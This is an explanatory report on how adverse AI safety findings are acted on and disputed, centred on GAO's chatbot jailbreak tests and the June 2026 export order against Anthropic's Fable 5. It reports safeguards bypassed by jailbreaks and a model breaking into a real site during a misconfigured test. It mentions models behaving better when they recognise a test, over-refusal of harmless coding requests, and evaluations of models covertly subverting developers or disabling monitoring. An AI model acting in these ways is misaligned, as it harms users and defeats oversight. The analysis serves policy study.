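# Acting first on adverse AI safety findings and settling disputes afterwards

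## What it means to act on a safety finding before it is contested

An adverse finding about an AI model is a conclusion by an outside evaluator or regulator that the model is unsafe or its developer's safeguards are inadequate. Developers often dispute such findings, and resolving the disputes takes time. Some legal regimes require the company to comply immediately but let it contest the finding afterwards. Others take no action against the product until the dispute has been decided.

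In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of the US Congress, covertly tested four public chatbots, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The safeguards of all four initially triggered refusals, deletions or account suspensions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that investigators then used common jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, and obtained usable plans for an attack from each chatbot in under 12 hours. "Those safeguards didn't work," GAO's Kevin Walsh said in an interview quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that GAO had set no baseline without AI and so could not measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what a person could manage without it. GAO's report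 contained no order or recommendations, which left open what should happen to the models while the two sides disagree.

In this case, about seven months passed between GAO's testing in April and the release of its findings in November. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and generally got more refusals and safer answers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. Because a dispute about a model can easily continue after the model has been replaced, the rules for the first days and weeks after a finding matter a great deal.

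### How a finding gains force

A safety finding gains binding force in steps, and a given regime may offer only some of them. A finding does not oblige anyone to act just because it is alarming, or even correct.

| Step | What changes for the developer |
|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing. The evaluator may tell the developer privately, or tell no one. |
| Publication | No legal duty, but customers, journalists and legislators can react. |
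| Duty to reply | The developer must answer by a deadline. The model stays available. |
| Referral to a regulator | A body with legal powers now has the evidence and may or may not use them. |
| Provisional order | The developer must restrict or withdraw the model for a limited time, on a preliminary view of the evidence. |
| Lasting ban | The model stays off the market until someone lifts the ban. |

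GAO acted on its findings by publishing them. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful capabilities, does the same with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, posting its results online with the method behind each. Publication works by informing other people's choices. For example, a buyer who reads that one model resists misuse better than another can switch to it. GAO's report gave buyers little help in choosing because it withheld which chatbot had produced which result.

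The four companies sent GAO written comments, and the exchange gives some idea of what a duty to reply could achieve. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO conceded several of Anthropic's points: the tests were a snapshot, were too few to be statistically significant, and could not be used to rank the chatbots against one another. OpenAI asked where particular details in the plans had come from, since investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. The exchange narrowed the argument a good deal, though it did not settle whether the models were too dangerous to leave available.

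The steps beyond referral are much more severe. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit a frontier model, one of the most advanced kind. According to a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk, provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable. But the power would apply only to an "imminent catastrophic risk", which *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines as one that is present or impending. An evaluator could find a serious weakness that falls far short of that threshold. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, has asked the sponsors for a fuller range of tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

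### The legal terms

Suppose a regulator orders a developer on a Monday to block all chemistry questions on its model and attend a hearing in three weeks. The block is an *interim measure*, a restriction that applies while the dispute about its basis is unresolved. It has *immediate effect* if the developer must comply from that Monday, even if it has filed a challenge. If a judge suspends the order on Wednesday, so that the model can answer chemistry questions again until the hearing, the judge has granted a *stay*.

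The *burden of proof* is the duty to persuade at the hearing. If the regulator has that burden and the evidence is evenly balanced, the block ends. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be. One successful jailbreak might give a regulator "reasonable grounds to suspect" a dangerous weakness without making the danger "more likely than not". A *determination on the merits* is a ruling, after both sides have argued their case, on whether the finding was correct. In this example, it would settle whether the safeguards let dangerous chemistry through.

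When a developer asks an American court to stay an order based on a safety finding, the court usually considers how likely the developer is to win and who would suffer from waiting. A judge with real doubts about the evidence may still leave the order in force because lifting it could do so much harm. Denying the stay therefore doesn't settle whether the finding is correct.

The party that goes to court or asks for a hearing does not necessarily bear the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would request an expedited hearing, but the Secretary would have to justify the order there (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A company that has to comply first therefore loses time, but it does not also have to prove that its model poses no catastrophic risk.

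### Who finds, when it binds and who decides

The source of a safety finding does not determine everything else about it, including whether anyone must act on it, though people often assume so when they argue about AI oversight. GAO is a public body with considerable authority, but its finding did not require the four companies to do anything. A private evaluator's finding could force a model offline the same day if a statute or contract gave it that effect.

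In Congress, the dispute has largely been about who should make safety findings. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models, while the FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the Commerce Department would license to assess the largest developers. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter comparing the two plans, also raises the question of how long a developer can survive a refusal. Under either plan, findings could be binding immediately or only after a hearing.

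Mandatory audits also leave open how soon anyone must act on a finding. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues for legal mandates for third-party evaluation, to correct the imbalance of power between evaluators and companies. The Illinois legislature took a step towards this by passing S.B. 315, the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a legal digest. An audit requirement guarantees that somebody will make findings, but whether a bad one leads to prompt action depends on what else the law requires.

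The later decision on whether the finding was right could fall to the agency that issued the order, an administrative judge, an ordinary court or a panel of technical experts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private IVO might report the problem, the Secretary would issue the order, an administrative hearing would review it, and the federal courts in Washington would make the final decision. Researchers have proposed a lighter process for flaws that never reach a regulator. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop at which Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a scheme for reporting flaws in AI systems. The scheme was modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities and included an adjudication process.

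Whoever decides will need the evidence, and so will the developer, because a developer that cannot rerun a test can do little more than criticize its design. GAO kept its prompts and methods out of the published report for safety reasons. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* notes that Anthropic still asked, in its October letter, for any additional detail that would let it reproduce the results.

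### What an evaluation measures

In an AI evaluation, researchers typically give a system questions or scenarios and analyse what it does. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, others test for bad behaviour, and others review the company's safety procedures. Testers usually check safeguards by red-teaming, which means acting as attackers and trying to persuade the model to do what the safeguards are meant to prevent.

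Adverse findings can support quite different claims. GAO ran its experiment once with each platform, which is enough to show that a determined person could get through, but not how often people would. Gray Swan reports the chance that a jailbreak attack succeeds within one attempt. On its test of safeguards against chemical weapons misuse, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent, which real ones probably are not.

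A successful bypass alone does little to single out a dangerous model. The UK's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a regulator that treated any jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal would have to withdraw them all. The regulator also needs to know what the attacker gains, so Anthropic's complaint about uplift has some force. GAO itself says that the information in the plans was not new, and that the chatbots' contribution was to assemble it within hours rather than weeks or months. That speed would help an attacker considerably, but GAO acknowledged that it had run no controlled comparison and said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. It also said it had assessed whether the information could help with planning, but had not tested whether an attack would succeed.

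Evaluations can mislead in either direction. A single-prompt test may pass a model that fails later in a conversation. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a model which handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Evaluators also increasingly worry that a model may behave better because it recognises the test. On the other side, a model can score well for safety by refusing everything, including pleas for help from people in crisis. Partly for this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones.

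Sometimes a finding is unreliable because the test environment was faulty. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an evaluation for OpenAI in which a supposedly isolated test environment could reach the public internet. A target's made-up name matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. The column raises the question of what happens if an evaluator discovers three months later that it had configured a test wrongly. If a regulator had restricted a model because of that test, the restriction would already have been in force for three months.

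### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator facing a disputed safety finding can mistakenly stop a safe model or leave a dangerous one running. Waiting for a full hearing makes the first mistake less likely, but it lets a dangerous model run until the hearing ends. Acting at once stops a dangerous model sooner but raises the risk of stopping a safe one.

The usual argument for acting at once is that a wrongly suspended model can be restored, whereas a mass-casualty attack cannot be undone. That seems right, but the argument is weaker if the suspension is long. The companies in the GAO case were already pointing to newer versions within months, so a 90-day suspension could take up much of a model's useful life. Users also lose access, including people who rely on the model for defensive security work or medical research.

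The mistakes also differ in how easily people notice them. Customers complain the day a service goes down, but a dangerous model left running may do no visible harm for months, which can lead officials to believe they were right to wait when they were only lucky. The weight each mistake deserves depends on how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and these can be compared numerically.

### Prior approval and ordinary penalties

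Under an act-first rule, a developer can release a model when it likes and must hold back only after an order based on a finding. This differs from prior approval, the system used for medicines, which keeps a product off the market until an official agrees. A slow review then delays the product even if nobody has found anything wrong.

In June 2026, the United States government declined to require permission before advanced AI models were released, but still intervened after release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, invited developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly authorised no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, the administration issued a directive covering models already released, which SecurityWeek summarises as requiring Anthropic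 to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive followed what the America First Policy Institute describes as a demonstration that Anthropic's models could be jailbroken.

Ordinary penalties come after the dispute. An authority brings a case against a company for breaking a rule, the company defends itself, and it pays if it loses. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, would fine large developers that fail to publish their risk assessment procedures or to report serious safety incidents, as National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026) explains. The prospect of a fine may make a developer more careful, but it does nothing about a particular model while the case is running.

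Act-first regimes also need penalties, because without them a company could ignore an order without consequence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that breaches an emergency order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. The penalty is for disobeying the order, so a developer convinced that the finding is mistaken would still have to comply while contesting it.

A lawsuit normally follows the slower timetable, in which the dispute is settled before anyone has to act. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five leading AI companies from developing or deploying new models, citing cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Filing the complaint did not restrain the companies, which can keep releasing models until the groups win, unless a judge grants a temporary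 halt.

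## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the two models, the Commerce Department restricted them, which it could do without a judge's permission. It was responding to a report that someone had got past their safeguards. Anthropic took both models offline that evening but disputed that the weakness mattered. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The models came back online on 1 July after negotiations.

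### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), these include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. The safety of the public release depended on these safeguards, so officials had reason to take a report of a gap in them seriously.

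The government knew about the release in advance. Anthropic says officials explicitly approved it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that Anthropic notified the government several times and nobody objected. The executive order of 2 June set up no formal approval process, so it isn't clear what an approval would have consisted of.

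Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call about something else with White House officials, who encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that the cyber capabilities of every frontier lab's models were a concern. Axios reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

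On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1pm the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it. The deadline passed, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm. By about 10pm users had lost access.

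The two sides still disagree about what Anthropic refused to do. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Amodei had declined to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue. Politico's account is consistent with both, since a developer that wants to see the evidence before acting can look obstructive to an official who believes the danger is immediate.

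Officials also had older grievances. Anthropic had been widening access to its Mythos models since April, including to a telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic ended that company's access when officials asked. Even so, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The Pentagon had separately designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. It is therefore hard to say how much of the decision rested on Amazon's finding.

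### How an is-informed letter works

An exporter can usually find out from published rules whether it needs a licence, but the government can also impose a requirement through an is-informed letter. In such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, where they apply to specific customers. The letters often come before a broader public rule.

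Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national and took effect immediately. It applied "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The second is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence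 users in countries such as China and Russia.

Section 744.22, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, lets officials act without seeking the company's view or proving actual diversion. Under the same section, officials must review licence applications with a presumption of denial. Anthropic was free to apply, but its application would probably have been refused.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* also gives a company 45 days to appeal an action to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security. The action stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay. The Under Secretary must answer in writing with reasons, so an appeal would have given Anthropic the explanation it did not receive on 12 June. But the rule sets no firm deadline for the answer, and the reviewer would not have been independent, because Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler runs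 the bureau and Kessler's superior had signed the letter.

### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out every user

Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to the models. Strictly speaking, it did not order Anthropic to switch them off. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The requirement therefore applied to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Ohio as well as to a user in Toronto.

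Anthropic already blocked users in adversary countries, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If it had kept the models open to Americans, some foreign nationals would almost certainly have got in, and each could have put the company in breach. It therefore closed both models to everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but the practical difficulty was real, and the shutdown was what officials had asked for at 1pm.

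BIS may not have had the power to restrict remote use of the models. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and the user receives only its answer. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

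The department could answer that access to a model leaks some of its technology, because a rival can send it a huge number of questions and train its own system on the replies, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive, because the regulations exclude machine-readable code from the deemed export rule even though people can work backwards from it to a program's source code. Lutnick also used section 744.22 against every foreign national, although it concerns military intelligence in named countries. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that worry about foreign military intelligence had some basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

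### What Amazon found and why Anthropic disputed it

Amazon's researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no specifics. Anthropic had read a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, but it had no confirmation that this report was the whole case against it.

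Anthropic's second objection was that the bypass was narrow. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company had also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, creating what it calls a safety margin. A small breach would unlock only tasks in that margin, not dangerous ones. Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as a breach of this kind.

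Anthropic's strongest evidence was a comparison with weaker models. By 30 June the company had found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic later said GAO's tests lacked this kind of baseline. If the June comparison was sound, attackers could still get every capability described in Amazon's report from other models after Fable 5 was removed.

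Outside experts mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and once advised on an international agreement controlling exports of such technology, had read the research. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she describes the model's behaviour as the ordinary work of finding, fixing and testing flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Their agreement is some evidence, but Moussouris got the research from Anthropic, and the signatories relied partly on their everyday use of other models.

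Anthropic's account also changed. On 12 June it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. On 30 June it acknowledged the exploit demonstration but still called the activity routine defensive work. Yet after the relaunch, Anthropic listed exploit development among the high-risk tasks it expects Fable 5 to block. The safeguards seem to have let through a kind of task they should have stopped, in a case too easy to do much harm. A regulator would want to know whether the technique also worked on harder cases. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it described no experiment that pushed the technique further.

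### The government's account of the evidence

Officials gave reasons for the order but hardly any facts. Bloomberg, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw it, reported that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could obtain the models. Both reports can be accurate, because diversion to military intelligence is the legal test in section 744.22, and Lutnick stated that conclusion without giving evidence for it.

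*Scoop* (2026) reports that one anonymous official told Axios the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Another told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This partly answers Anthropic's comparison. Haiku might match Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, but it has no Mythos-level abilities behind its safeguards. On this view, even a minor bypass is worrying because it suggests that a more serious one could follow. This argument depends on evidence that the technique could lead further, and the officials offered none.

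Kessler gave the main on-the-record account at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. Asked about reports that Jassy's call had prompted the letter, Kessler replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and said the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler then said that such assessments were the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, CAISI's parent agency, explains that the center tests frontier models before and after release under agreements with their developers.

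Kessler's answer does not explain the timing. Lutnick's letter came only about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, which left little time for a new evaluation. CAISI may have relied on work it had done before the 9 June release, but then it is puzzling that nobody in government objected to the release. S&P Global's account of the hearing does not describe what CAISI tested or found.

Kessler also said that no interagency review was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter. Cutting off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people could therefore take fewer sign-offs than a single licence application. The NSA was reportedly involved, so BIS was not acting alone, but an informal consultation leaves no record for outsiders to examine.

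The public knows CAISI's view only through Anthropic, which wrote on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This does not contradict the order, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. But it suggests that the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had got past. CAISI's results would help a good deal in judging the order.

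House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask why the department had acted and whether other companies should expect the same, Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. In August, senators were still asking which agencies evaluate model risk and which officials make the decisions, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

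### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan describe an impasse by Tuesday 16 June and reports of a possible deal two days later.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Mythos 5 therefore returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model, since vetted defenders have little reason to jailbreak it.

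Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it gives little idea of how well the model would resist others. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too cautious, and the new classifier refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, passing them to the less capable Opus 4.8.

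The settlement covered much more than the classifier. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic was more specific in its own announcement. It promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, said it would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and offered staff and computing power for joint research.

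Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the withdrawal letter contained no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The law firm had an interest in the matter because it had represented a customer that sued over the order. But the general appeal rule would leave much the same gap, since it applies only after BIS has acted.

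### A proposed score for jailbreak severity

In June the two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine a jailbreak's level.

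| Criterion | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The output greatly speeds up experts at a dangerous task |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
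| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may raise this level, for example if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

On Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the finding would be CJS-0. The scale would have narrowed the June dispute to a question an outsider could test by running other models on the same code. The score would still depend on the choice of task, because an assessor who tried the technique on harder code might find a gain even if Amazon's results alone suggested none.

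The scale also depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before any other tool could would have scored high, but the same result scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. That makes sense for a known flaw, but if several companies release models with the same dangerous ability, a jailbreak of any one of them scores lower because it adds less to what the others offer, even though attackers as a whole are better off.

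Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. This is faster than waiting for a full investigation, but Anthropic would still assess the finding before acting. The severity scale does not bind the government, so officials could again restrict a model over a finding that its developer scored at zero.

### Whether anyone ruled on the finding

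The dispute came closest to a court through Legion LegalTech, a US company that had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the complaint argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case once access returned. Even if the case had continued, a judge could have decided it without reading Amazon's report, by holding that remote access is not an export.

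No court or other independent body decided whether the finding justified the order, and Lutnick's withdrawal of the order did not settle the question. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, from Fox Business, quotes a statement in which Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests that something had improved, but the phrase does not show how serious the risk had been on 12 June.

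Supporters of the order can say that it produced a fix within 18 days. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was that the issue was not real and it would do nothing. Anthropic disputes this, but it did regard the behaviour as a borderline case, and it might well have left the classifier alone without pressure. The order probably brought about the fix, or at least hastened it. It is much less clear that the models had to be offline while Anthropic worked on it. A deadline of a week or two, backed by the threat of controls, might have achieved the same result. The fix may not have been what ended the restrictions, because an official had tied them to the hardening of government systems.

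Critics can argue that the government recalled a major product over a minor finding. The public evidence favours their view that what Amazon reported was minor, because Anthropic named other models that could do the same and officials never publicly rebutted the comparison. But nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it gave the research to. The government may have had more evidence, including whatever the other companies said in their calls.

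Both accounts could be right, since a company can quickly fix a weakness that was never very dangerous. Whether the fix was worth 18 days of lost access depends on how much harm the weakness could have done, and the government has published no estimate of that. Kessler said at the July hearing that other developers now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary route in the June executive order.

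## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: findings that do not bind

The US government could restrict Fable 5 in June 2026 because it claimed a power under export law. Outside evaluators have no such power, but Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting some of them work inside the companies, where they can learn far more about a model than by sending it prompts. The published terms of these arrangements mostly cover what evaluators may see and publish. None requires a company to pause, restrict or withdraw a model after an adverse finding.

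### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

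In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories promise that an internal team will ensure "any issues are remediated" and that a board committee will have a similar duty. This is the nearest any of these arrangements comes to a duty to act on a finding. But the company's own staff and directors decide what counts as an issue and what counts as fixing it. The signatories wanted problems resolved "promptly" but set no deadline and said nothing about taking a model out of use in the meantime.

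The outside auditor's job is also limited to assessing whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which is different from assessing whether the model is safe. A company could pass with a weak filter that works as designed.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories chose no common auditor or testing method. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies would hire their outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has agreed on the standards they should apply.

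### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study how AI models behave and how well safeguards work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord. Depending on the assessment, evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training).

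| Evaluator | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish most of what staff say |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
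| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment illustrates how much an evaluator could find without being able to stop a company from using a model. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that tough tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo concluded that a model had tried to disable its monitoring, that would undermine OpenAI's argument that the model was safe to use, and Apollo could publish the conclusion. But under the published terms, OpenAI could keep using the model while disputing the conclusion.

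Goodfire's findings may have the most direct effect, because OpenAI expects its researchers to use them to make models safer. OpenAI and Transluce hope to run a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would give Transluce information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomes OpenAI's new agreements with evaluators but argues that they fall well short of that promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, they can talk only to certain staff, and none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, who saw auditors negotiate for small improvements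 in access, recalled asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Balesni is not a neutral witness, having been one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired.

### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. One section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that its models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from the kinds of misalignment it thought more plausible.

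METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its assessment of that section on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

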